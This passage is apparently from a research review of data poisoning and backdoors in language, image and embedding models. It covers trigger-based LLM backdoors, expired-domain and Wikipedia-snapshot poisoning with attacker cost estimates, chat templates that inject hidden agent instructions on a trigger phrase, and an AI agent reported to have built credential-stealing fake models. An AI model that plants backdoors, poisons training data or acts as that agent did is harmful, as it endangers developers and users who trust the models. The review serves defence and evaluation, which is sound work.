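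It is also possible to limit the trait during training. Liu and colleagues use a fixed set of test answers to measure how far the student has drifted towards a trait, and write this drift as $\delta$. They then add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\lambda\big[\max(0,\ \delta-\tau_{\text{high}})^2+\max(0,\ \tau_{\text{low}}-\delta)^2\big]$$

The penalty is zero while the drift stays between the two limits $\tau_{\text{low}}$ and $\tau_{\text{high}}$. If the limits are −0.1 and 0.1, a drift of 0.05 adds no penalty, while a drift of 0.3 adds a penalty of $0.04\lambda$. So the student can learn its main task freely as long as it doesn't move far along this one direction.

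This cut the share of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. It also consistently reduced the transfer of animal preferences in the main tests with a Qwen model. But the developer must already know the trait to measure the drift, so the method offers little protection against a trait that an attacker has chosen in secret.

### From small students to large training runs

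Most of these students had between 160 million and 35 billion parameters, and most experiments fine-tuned them almost entirely on one teacher's output. Such experiments can prove that a kind of transfer is possible, but their percentages don't predict what would happen in a large training run with many data sources. For Phantom Transfer, the poison rate mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. This attack would therefore probably achieve little if the attacker supplied only a small part of a large collection, unlike backdoors whose success depends on a fixed number of documents.

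Larger students are not necessarily safer. Draganov and colleagues tested 30 public figures on Gemma-3 students with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the preference took hold for a larger share of the figures in the larger students, though this is only one family of models. Tang and colleagues got their strongest transfer between different Pythia models after training the students for so long that they became worse at ordinary language, which a developer would try to avoid.

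The researchers chose traits that are easy to measure. According to Nature Asia's summary, Cloud and colleagues call favourite animals and trees simplistic and want more research on complex traits. The later experiments suggest that a trait spreads more easily if the student already has some of it. Counting letters, which the student could already do a little, transferred through plain text, but imitating an unfamiliar network did not. Common stereotypes spread far better than their opposites. If this pattern holds in large models, bad habits learned in pretraining are a greater risk than entirely new behaviour.

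A company can test its own training process by having a suspect teacher and a clean version of it answer the same questions, then training one student on each set of answers. Dubiński and colleagues did this for letter counting. Only the suspect teacher's student improved, so the gain must have come from that teacher's special training. The comparison works without finding the signal in the data, but it reveals only the traits the company thinks to measure.

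## Whether attackers can reach real datasets and published models

In most experiments so far, researchers gave the attacker access to the training data or the weights and then measured the damage. Outside the laboratory, attackers first have to get that access.

### Buying the websites behind a dataset

Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images from the original websites. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put new images at the old addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured what share of each collection an attacker could take over this way. The last column below multiplies the paper's minimum share for each collection by the collection's size.

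| Collection | Pictures (millions) | On expired domains (%) | Buyable for $1,000 (%) | Buyable pictures, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 204,000 |
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 | 1.04 | 0.08 | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | 3.70 | 0.17 | 4,400 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures, by spending $60 a year on expired domains that hosted them. New datasets are vulnerable too. Domains hosting 0.1% of COYO-700M were already for sale on the day it was released, because they had expired during the nearly year-long collection process.

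The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the purchase. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each collection and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, which are part of the published list. To test whether this matters, the researchers found pictures with suitable captions on domains they could afford, replaced 1,000 of them in their own copy of LAION-400M, and trained a CLIP-type model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. In a second test, with the same number of poisoned pictures, Stable Diffusion's safety filter wrongly flagged a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Carlini and Terzis had needed far fewer pictures for a similar attack, but they wrote their own captions and their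 dataset was over 100 times smaller.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching for domains that had changed both owner and pictures. In Conceptual Captions they found one, whose new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they found none, but they could easily have missed a small attack, because they inspected only a few thousand of the about 4 million domains with at least one changed picture.

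Developers can now prevent the attack for some collections. The maintainers of six, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, have published a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Carlini and colleagues added an option to check these hashes to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. But websites often resize or re-encode pictures for harmless reasons, which also changes the hash. Of the 2.9 million Conceptual Captions pictures still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hash, so a developer who checks would lose 62% of them. Three collections released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Hashes also don't help if a picture was already poisoned when the maintainers collected it. This could happen with Nightshade, a poisoning tool that people downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days.

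### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Volunteers usually remove vandalism from Wikipedia quickly, but many developers train models on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. A malicious edit that is online when the snapshot program copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently.

Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict when the program would copy an article. It copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so an article copied five hours into one snapshot would be copied about five hours into the next. Most of their predictions were within about 30 minutes of their best estimate of the true time. Roughly a third of reversions took more than an hour, so some well-timed edits would survive long enough to be copied.

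The researchers conclude that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. This figure is the share of edits that would get into the snapshot if the attacker edited every article once, though Wikipedia would block anyone who tried. For a small attack, it is more useful to read it as a chance of about one in 15 that each edit gets in. Among 35 other languages, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the estimates across languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits and based these estimates on Wikipedia's public records.

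They suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that it could include moderators' corrections. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, now directs users to a new export system, and an entry on Wikimedia Phabricator, where its engineers track their work, marks the old format as outdated. The 6.5% estimate relied on the old procedure, so it may no longer hold, but the new exports may still be vulnerable to timed edits.

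### How many documents a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning a language model depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Researchers had previously expressed the poison needed as a share, which suggested that larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more text.

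The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter at each size, and trained some additional smaller models on half or twice that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each run three times, which made 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

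They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

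Tests of other behaviours gave similar results. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

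The pattern may not hold at larger scales. The largest run used 260 billion tokens, while Carlini and colleagues put the ideal amount of training data for a model with 500 billion parameters at 11 trillion, about 40 times as much. It is also unclear how well such backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Apertus* (2025), which introduces an open language model of that name, describes an experiment that could help answer the question. The model's developers put 50 poisoned conversations into the pretraining data, each twice, to see whether the behaviour would survive later training.

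### Why 250 is not a general rule

A rare trigger phrase is an easy target because it has no clean examples to outweigh, unlike the ordinary words that Nightshade attacks.

Souly and colleagues also measured only models' generated text, not embeddings. For encoders, the number of poisoned examples needed varies with the method. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, smaller sets of poisoned pairs became less effective as the collection grew.

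The main obstacle for synthetic data, which stops most ordinary poison, is that the developer's prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the student model gets almost entirely clean text. Some developers also train on web pages that a language model has rewritten. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. An attacker targeting models trained on synthetic text would therefore do better with plausible falsehoods than with the well-known 250-document backdoor.

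### Getting enough documents into a training set

At one chance in 15, getting 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles into a snapshot would take about 3,800 well-timed edits. Graf and colleagues studied an easier way in, the comment sections of other people's websites. They estimated the chance that a planted comment reaches a training set as

$$P(\text{page allows comments})\times P(\text{crawler keeps the comment})\times P(\text{page passes the filters})$$

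In a sample of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text for many language models, 3.4% had comment sections. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the quality filters. Together, these rates imply that an attacker could get a comment into the training set through about 0.13% of pages. To get 250 pages with planted comments into the training set, the attacker would have to check about 190,000 pages and post on the roughly 6,400 that have comment sections.

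This estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. To avoid harming real websites, Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages, so no moderator or spam filter could delete the replacements. The comments were also much shorter, averaging 37.5 words compared with 1,680 tokens for the documents in the 250-document experiment, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant the same backdoor.

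They did test how comments in the training data can affect a model. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models came to prefer the favoured company. After ordinary instruction training, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, but under 15% remained in one with 709 million parameters.

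Some people are already trying to poison training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed the output of tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Nepenthes traps a crawler in an endless maze of computer-generated pages, mainly to waste its time. Poison Fountain supplies text and code with deliberate errors. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three websites running such tools. Of these, 495 came from the Nepenthes maze and 14 from Poison Fountain.

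One Nepenthes page, captured in 2025, also got into FineWeb, a public training dataset. It includes a passage about the Red Sox playing the Dutch, and FineWeb's language filter gave the page a 98.5% probability of being English. Zhang and colleagues scanned only part of FineWeb, so the dataset may contain a few more such pages.

This is good evidence that deliberately bad text can reach a real dataset, but not that it has harmed a model. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the data, and all three websites belonged to the tools' own developers. Poison Fountain's errors also vary from document to document, with no common trigger for a model to learn. Fourteen such documents would be very unlikely to noticeably affect a large model.

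The filters would offer little protection against a larger campaign. In a sample of Poison Fountain's code, 66.5% of the files had faults such as broken logic, but 93.6% of its code passed the filters of StarCoder2, a model trained on public code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. For Poison Fountain's prose, the pass rate ranged from 0.1% to 50.8% depending on the filter, and most rejections came from a formatting rule that rejected genuine technical manuals even more often.

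### Malicious files on model hubs

An attacker who publishes a model doesn't have to get past anyone's data filters. Hugging Face, the largest public hub, lets anyone upload models. Attackers do use it, but in the recent cases described here they hid malicious instructions or programs in the files around a model, or uploaded no working model at all. None of these cases involved corrupted weights.

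*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories, which found five malicious ones. Two of them had a program for taking over Windows computers hidden at the end of the model file, in a part that normal software never reads. The attacker later changed the chat template, a small script that prepares each conversation for the model, so that the model's replies would include a request to run a command that started the program. In another group of the malicious repositories, a trigger phrase in the user's message made the template add hidden instructions for an AI agent.

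That second attack looks just like a backdoor from the outside, but the weights are clean, and replacing the template removes it. The "victims" in the title are 2,428 downloads, and one person can download a model several times. *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026) reports that Hugging Face has since blocked the five models.

Other attackers need only a model's name. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes fake copies of the language model Qwen2 that used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. One of the most popular copies contained no neural network. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how an AI agent uploaded fake models that stole passwords and keys. The agent tested the first one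 on its own machine and published its own keys. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog found no real victim.

Image generators have had similar problems. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in Diffusers, a widely used library for running them. An attacker could use these flaws to run code on any computer that loaded a malicious repository.

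Attackers probably prefer malicious code because it benefits them immediately, while a backdoor in the weights is useful only if someone builds the model into a product and the trigger later reaches it. But malicious code is also the kind of attack that scanners can find. Düzgün's scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden data, and it would have missed a backdoor in a model's weights. Its count of five therefore can't be used to estimate how many poisoned models the hub contains.

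### How widely companies use downloaded models

A poisoned model could spread widely before anyone noticed. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as the investigation's main examples.

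IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses adapted Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it estimates that replacing one could take six months. Neither company paid the developers, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use such models.

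The committees are concerned about dependence on China, and these figures are not evidence that anyone tampered with the models. But their point about tracing applies to open models from any country. Someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. If the original had a backdoor, companies using models derived from it might not know they were affected. The figures mostly cover language models. For encoders, download counts, such as the 300 million for MiniLM, are still the best indication of exposure.

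### What a lack of reported harm can show

None of the incidents above is a confirmed case of a poisoned encoder or generator harming users, but this is only weak evidence that no such harm has occurred. A good backdoor leaves accuracy and image quality almost unchanged, so ordinary tests miss it. Someone who sees a wrong search result or a strange picture will probably assume the model simply made a mistake. To confirm an attack, an investigator would have to trace the mistake to a particular model, find out who altered it, and rule out an accident in training. A company that confirmed an attack might still choose not to publish it.

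Suppose, for illustration, that each poisoned model has a 5% chance of leading to a public report. The chance of seeing no reports would be 60% with ten such models in use and 0.6% with a hundred. A lack of reports is therefore much stronger evidence against widespread attacks than against a few careful ones. It also counts more against crude attacks, such as adding an obvious logo to every picture, because more people would notice them.

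### Official guidance

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) separates attacks on predictive AI from attacks on generative AI. For predictive systems, it covers altered inputs, poisoning and loss of privacy. For generative systems, it adds supply-chain attacks, such as tampering with a model or dataset, and malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. It also describes defences against each type of attack and their limitations. Encoders don't clearly belong to either category, because an encoder alone doesn't predict labels or generate content. Someone assessing a downloaded encoder would need to combine the advice on poisoning and supply chains.

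OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, covers embeddings more directly in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. The entry warns that attackers can exploit how a system generates, stores or retrieves embeddings to insert harmful content, manipulate answers or read private data. It concentrates on chatbots that look up text before answering, so it applies more to the planted passages described earlier than to a backdoor in an image encoder. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP added the category in the 2025 edition and kept it in the 2026 edition.

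Companies that download models can also verify a model's origin before testing it, as recommended in guidance described in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026). This order makes sense because a backdoored model can pass the tests. Verification protects against impostors like the fake Qwen2 models, but it can't show whether the original developer trained on poisoned data.

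## How well the usual measures capture the damage

Most of the results above show how often an attack succeeded and how little the model's ordinary performance changed. Both measures can miss serious harm, and using a different measure can change which of two attacks looks stronger.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

*BackdoorDM* ran nine backdoor attacks on diffusion models under common conditions and used two graders to judge whether the attacker's chosen result appeared in a picture. One was an image classifier with a fixed list of categories, and the other was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can answer questions about pictures. The table covers five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that are meant to turn dogs into cats when the prompt contains a trigger. The two PaaS attacks misuse methods for teaching a generator a new object from a few pictures.

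| Attack | ASR, classifier (%) | ASR, GPT-4o (%) | Rest of the prompt preserved (%) | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 95.4 | 96.8 | 5.5 | 19.3 |
| PaaS, textual inversion | 76.3 | 88.7 | 30.3 | 18.4 |
| PaaS, DreamBooth | 43.3 | 51.3 | 60.2 | 38.3 |
| EvilEdit | 37.1 | 61.1 | 85.3 | 17.7 |
| BadT2I | 24.8 | 40.3 | 82.2 | 18.0 |

The graders' scores for EvilEdit differ by 24 percentage points, enough to change its rank. It ranks behind the DreamBooth attack under the classifier but ahead of it under GPT-4o.

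For the fourth column, GPT-4o listed everything else requested in the prompt and checked whether each item appeared. Rickrolling is clearly the best attack by success rate alone, but its pictures contained almost nothing else the user had requested, probably because this version replaces the whole prompt. An attacker who wants to add a cat to the requested scene without the user noticing would do better with EvilEdit. The measure is coarse. For a prompt about three black dogs running on a beach, it covers only the beach and not the dogs.

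A low attack success rate can also make a defence look better than it is. T2IShield, a defence that finds the trigger and edits it out of the model, cut the success rate of all five attacks to zero. Accuracy on ordinary prompts, which had been between 71% and 84%, also fell to zero. Either the repaired generators no longer drew anything the user asked for, or the evaluation went wrong.

### Damage to prompts without the trigger

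An attack success rate covers only inputs with the trigger. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) examined how a backdoor affects prompts without it. Chen and Zhu used the Rickrolling attack to alter the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that a trigger would make any picture black and white. When they asked for a black-and-white photo of a cat, without the trigger, the altered model drew the cat in colour.

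To measure such changes, they define the *Semantic Drift Score* of a prompt $x$ as

$$\mathrm{SDS}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\,f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

where $f_{\text{clean}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{bd}}(x)$ are the prompt's embeddings from the clean and the backdoored encoder. The score is 0 if both embeddings point the same way. If the clean embedding is (1, 0) and the backdoored one is (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and the score is 0.2.

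They tested three versions of Rickrolling, with black-and-white pictures, blurry pictures and dogs as the targets. For each style, 120 related prompts combined 20 subjects, such as a city or a cake, with six wordings of the style, such as "grayscale photo". The 120 control prompts used neutral wordings such as "studio photo". For the dog version, the related prompts named kinds of dog. On average, the related prompts drifted 9.43 times as far as the controls for the black-and-white version, 3.17 times for the blurry version and 1.50 times for the dog version.

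These ratios don't show whether the drift is large enough to change a picture. Chen and Zhu therefore generated pictures with the clean and backdoored models from the same random noise, and used a clean CLIP model to score how well each picture matched its prompt. With the black-and-white backdoor, scores fell significantly more for related prompts than for controls. Some fell by about 0.10, a third of the usual score of about 0.30.

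The dog backdoor showed no significant difference ($p=0.83$). Chen and Zhu argue that the worst-affected dog prompts still suffered severe failures, but their figures hardly support this. At the worst 5% of prompts, the score fell by 0.026 for dogs and 0.023 for controls. At the worst 1%, the controls did slightly worse. The audit is therefore good evidence that the black-and-white backdoor harms ordinary users, but not that the dog backdoor does.

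### Why the damage spreads around the target

Chen and Zhu explain the drift as a local deformation of the embedding space. The attacker's training pulls every prompt with the trigger towards the target and is also meant to keep clean prompts in place. The effect resembles pinching a rubber sheet, which hardly moves the pinched point and leaves distant parts flat but stretches the area around the point.

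In symbols, let $\Delta f(x)$ be the backdoored embedding minus the clean one. For a prompt that differs from the target $x_0$ by a small amount $\delta$,

$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta)\approx\Delta f(x_0)+J\delta$$

The first term, the movement of the target itself, is small. The sensitivity matrix $J$ measures how quickly the movement changes from one prompt to the next. If $J$ is large, two prompts with nearly the same meaning can move by quite different amounts.

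Chen and Zhu estimated how sharply movement changes between neighbouring prompts. For each pair, they divided the difference between the prompts' movements by the distance between their clean embeddings. This ratio was higher around black-and-white prompts than around controls. The differences in movement also lay mostly along two directions, so many prompts shifted together. Chen and Zhu think styles suffer more than objects because prompts about many subjects share the same style direction.

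This damage also depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. Textual inversion, which trains the embedding of one new word and leaves the rest of the encoder unchanged, caused almost none.

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning disturbs black-and-white prompts more than others even when the data is harmless. Chen and Zhu also fine-tuned a clean encoder on harmless data, but they tested it only on general prompts, so they cannot rule this out.

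Chen and Zhu's evidence from other attacks is weaker. For Nightshade, they used 100 openly mislabelled pictures of pets, without the hidden changes that define that attack. For Noisy Alignment, with lorikeets as the target, pictures of other birds drifted more than unrelated pictures. Separately trained encoders can represent the same geometry along different axes, so before measuring drift they rotated one set of embeddings to match the other as closely as possible. They fitted this rotation to unrelated pictures, which would make unrelated pictures appear to drift less even without a backdoor.

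Chen and Zhu also argue that removing the trigger leaves the damage in place. T2IShield gives the trigger the same effect as an empty prompt, which should change little for prompts that don't contain the trigger. Their argument is plausible, but they did not measure the drift after such a repair. They suggest training the encoder to match a clean one on varied prompts, which would require access to a clean encoder.

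### Averages

Earlier tests of Rickrolling found only a small fall in the average CLIP score, from about 0.30 to 0.28. Chen and Zhu say the fall is small because the score is averaged over a general test set, which contains few prompts about any one style.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 prompts with equal scores, and a backdoor cuts the scores of 50 of them by 60%. The average falls by 0.3% (0.5% × 60%). Few developers would investigate such a small change, yet anyone who asks for the affected style gets much worse pictures.

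Accuracy can mislead in the same way. In the earlier example, 1% of patients have the diagnosis and half of those patients are women, so a model that misses all of these women loses at most half a percentage point of accuracy.

### What FID responds to

To calculate FID, researchers embed a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones with Inception-V3, an encoder trained to classify ImageNet pictures. They then compare the averages $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

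$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $r$ stands for real, $g$ stands for generated, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If an embedding were a single number, FID would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. With averages of 2 and 2.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, it would be 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

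FID depends heavily on what Inception-V3 learned. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) notes that the embeddings come from a layer only one simple step before the ImageNet class scores. FID therefore responds to class information that may have little to do with a picture's quality. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) adds that encoders trained for recognition learn to ignore texture and sharpness, which people notice. This may help explain why FID barely changed when generators learned to add faint backdoor patterns to one class of pictures.

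The formula also uses only averages and covariances. *MIND* (2026) points out that two sets of pictures can agree on both and still be very different. For example, suppose half of the faces in a collection are male, half wear glasses and half smile, and the three features are independent. An attacker could change the collection so that all the men without glasses and all the women with glasses smile, and nobody else does. Each feature would still occur in half of the faces, and each pair of features would still be uncorrelated. If the embedding consisted of these three features, the FID between the original and altered collections would be zero.

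A changed correlation between two features does affect $\Sigma$, so in principle FID can register it. But the effect may be tiny. If two yes/no features each occur in half of the pictures and their correlation rises from 0 to 0.5, these two features add only 0.034 to FID. The smallest change in the tests of TEMPO-Diffusion was 0.19. (Real embeddings spread a feature over many numbers, so the actual effect could be larger.)

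A more serious problem is the choice of real pictures for the comparison. Mohus and colleagues point out that a developer would normally compare a generator's output with its training data, which in associative poisoning is the poisoned dataset. A generator that reproduces the false correlation then gets a better FID score than one that does not, because its output is closer to the poisoned data.

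Small differences in FID are hard to interpret. The estimate has a bias that depends on both the generator and the number of images, so researchers typically use 10,000 or 50,000 images. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) cites evidence that FID can differ from human judgment and miss gradual improvements. Developers can also train a generator to lower such a score directly, as *AdvFD* (2026) does. An attacker could presumably do the same with a backdoored generator, and a low score would then be poor evidence that the generator is safe.

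Newer measures solve some of these problems. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) uses DINOv2 embeddings and scores fidelity (whether generated pictures resemble real ones) separately from coverage (whether they include the full variety of real ones). If a generator never drew women with high cheekbones, its coverage score against a clean collection should fall. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* splits the Fréchet distance by direction, with each direction's share adding to the total, which could help a defender find a change concentrated in one feature.

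These measures still rely on an encoder, and attackers can fool encoders, including DINOv2. Mohus and Li cite a study in which neither FID nor the Inception Score, an older measure, could detect adversarial examples.

### When distance and usefulness disagree

For synthetic tables, Cormode and colleagues distinguish *fidelity*, how closely the data resembles the original, from *utility*, how well it serves a particular purpose. General distances can measure fidelity, but utility has no general measure because the same table can be good for one task and useless for another.

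Changes in the distributions of a table's columns don't reliably show whether an attack has harmed predictions. If an attacker shuffles the diagnosis column in a table of patients, every column keeps the same distribution, but nobody can use the table to predict the diagnosis. If the attacker instead fills an irrelevant column with random values, the distance from the original rises, but predictions are just as good. Liu and colleagues found the same mismatch in their label-flipping tests.

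Cormode and colleagues describe *data swapping*, a method from the late 20th century that protects privacy in sources such as census data by exchanging values between people's records. It preserves each column's distribution exactly but can break the correlations between columns. Associative poisoning of continuous features swaps values in the same way, but to create a correlation. Checking each column on its own therefore cannot distinguish data swapped for privacy from data poisoned by this attack.

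Training on synthetic data and testing on real data avoids the problem of irrelevant columns, but it measures performance only on the tasks that someone thinks to test. It also misses backdoors like those Lu and colleagues tested if the real test data does not contain the trigger.

### Comparisons that a victim cannot make

Researchers usually create a backdoored model from a clean one, so they can compare the two. The Semantic Drift Score requires both models. So does LPIPS as *BackdoorDM* uses it, to compare the images the two models generate from the same prompt and noise. A victim usually has no clean model, and Mohus and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect even a dataset guaranteed to be clean.

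However, attackers often start from a well-known public model, and a user who knows which one can download the original and compute the drift. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes embeddings, so the user would have to look for drift concentrated around one concept without knowing which concept was attacked.

Some checks need no clean model. For example, a user can ask for a hundred black-and-white pictures and count how many come out in colour. This works for any concept the user thinks to test, but a poor result could also mean the generator was never good at that style.

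### Re-tests and benchmarks

A paper that introduces an attack often reports success rates from conditions that suit it. In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks that poison the training images of contrastive encoders, using the same four training methods for each attack. On CIFAR-10, the poison rate was 1% and the target class was trucks. The table gives the range of success rates across the training methods.

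| Attack | ASR on CIFAR-10 (%) | ASR on ImageNet-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 13–39 | Near chance |
| PoisonedEncoder | About 10 (chance) | Not tested |
| CorruptEncoder | About 10 (chance) | Not tested |
| CTRL | 10–98 | Near chance |
| BLTO | 91–93 | About 10 points lower |
| Noisy Alignment | 88–100 | About 85–100 |

CTRL, which hides a faint pattern in a picture's colours, worked almost every time with SimCLR but not at all with MoCo v2, so a single success rate for CTRL would mean little.

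The results also differ from those in the Noisy Alignment paper, where the attack by Saha and colleagues succeeded 34% to 70% of the time on ImageNet-100, and Noisy Alignment succeeded only 65% of the time with SimCLR. Dai and colleagues attribute the failure of the older attack to its patch, which had a fixed size in pixels and so covered a much smaller share of ImageNet's larger pictures.

They think PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder failed because both assume the target class is absent from the training pictures. That can't be the whole explanation for CorruptEncoder, which reached 20% to 55% in the earlier tests even though the target class was present. For PoisonedEncoder, the success rate may be the wrong measure, because the attack was not designed to use a trigger.

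A backdoor can have an effect even when its success rate is low. Dai and colleagues wanted to use weak backdoors as watermarks, so that a dataset's owner could tell whether someone had trained on it. They calculated the average cosine similarity between pictures with the trigger and subtracted the average for the same pictures without it.

The attack by Saha and colleagues succeeded 13% of the time with MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10, barely above chance. Yet the trigger raised the similarity between embeddings by 0.054, compared with at most 0.024 in encoders trained on three other datasets. An encoder trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures would be a fairer comparison, because the other encoders differ from this one in more than the backdoor.

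Their results for Noisy Alignment on ImageNet-100 are puzzling. The trigger raised the similarity between embeddings by 0.14 to 0.60, but it raised the similarity between downstream classifiers' final labels by at most 0.01. The second increase should be much larger if nearly every picture with the trigger got the same label, as the success rates suggest. The success rates describe the encoder before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor, or the figures may contain an error. One entry in the same table, −3.54, is certainly wrong, because two average cosines can't differ by more than 2.

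*BackdoorDM* also failed to match some published results. It tested BadDiffusion on faces with the same kind of trigger and target as Chou and colleagues, and measured an error of 0.26 at a poison rate of 50%, whereas they had reported 0.003 at 20%. The paper suggests that longer training might help. BiBadDiff, which only mislabels some of the training pictures, succeeded 34% of the time in *BackdoorDM*'s tests. Its creators had used simple prompts of the form "a photo of a dog", while *BackdoorDM* used more complex descriptions.

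Success rates also depend on the generator. In the benchmark, BadT2I's attack on dogs succeeded 40% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only 8% on version 2.0. Rickrolling's success rate fell much less, from 97% to 84%.

Benchmarks also become outdated. TERD caught every triggered input from three older attacks in *BackdoorDM* but missed the later TooBad backdoors.

### What the literature reviews show

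Early research concentrated on privacy and on attacks against models already in use. In the review by Mohus and Li, whose search ended in August 2022, 79% of the 42 papers on GANs concerned privacy and 24% concerned the integrity of the output. Of the 25 papers on autoencoders, 92% covered attacks on models already in use and 12% covered attacks on models in training. Research on backdoors has grown since then, but work on synthetic tables still deals mainly with privacy, as the survey by Cormode and colleagues shows.

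The January 2026 review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* compares attacks by success rate, loss of clean accuracy and transfer to other tasks. Its comparison has no column for damage to clean inputs near the target. It also lists a success rate above 90% for Carlini and Terzis without giving the poison rate, although their attack succeeded 50% of the time at a poison rate of 0.01%. The review found no solid work on backdoors for sensor data, such as readings from wearable health devices.

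### What a sound evaluation would report

For an attack with a trigger, researchers should report how often the trigger produces the target result on the attacked model and on a clean one. BadEncoder's house-number test shows why the clean-model rate matters. Researchers should also report the number of attempts and of separately trained models behind every rate. Zero successes in 150 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. If a person or a model judges success, a second judge should grade at least a sample.

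Tests on ordinary inputs should include a separate group of inputs close to the target, and should report results for the worst 5% as well as the average. Comparing these results with those of a clean model given a similar amount of harmless fine-tuning would show how much of the damage comes from the backdoor. Evaluations of an encoder should cover several downstream tasks and the embeddings themselves. Raw scores should accompany ratios such as relative efficiency, which depends on the strength of the specialised attack.

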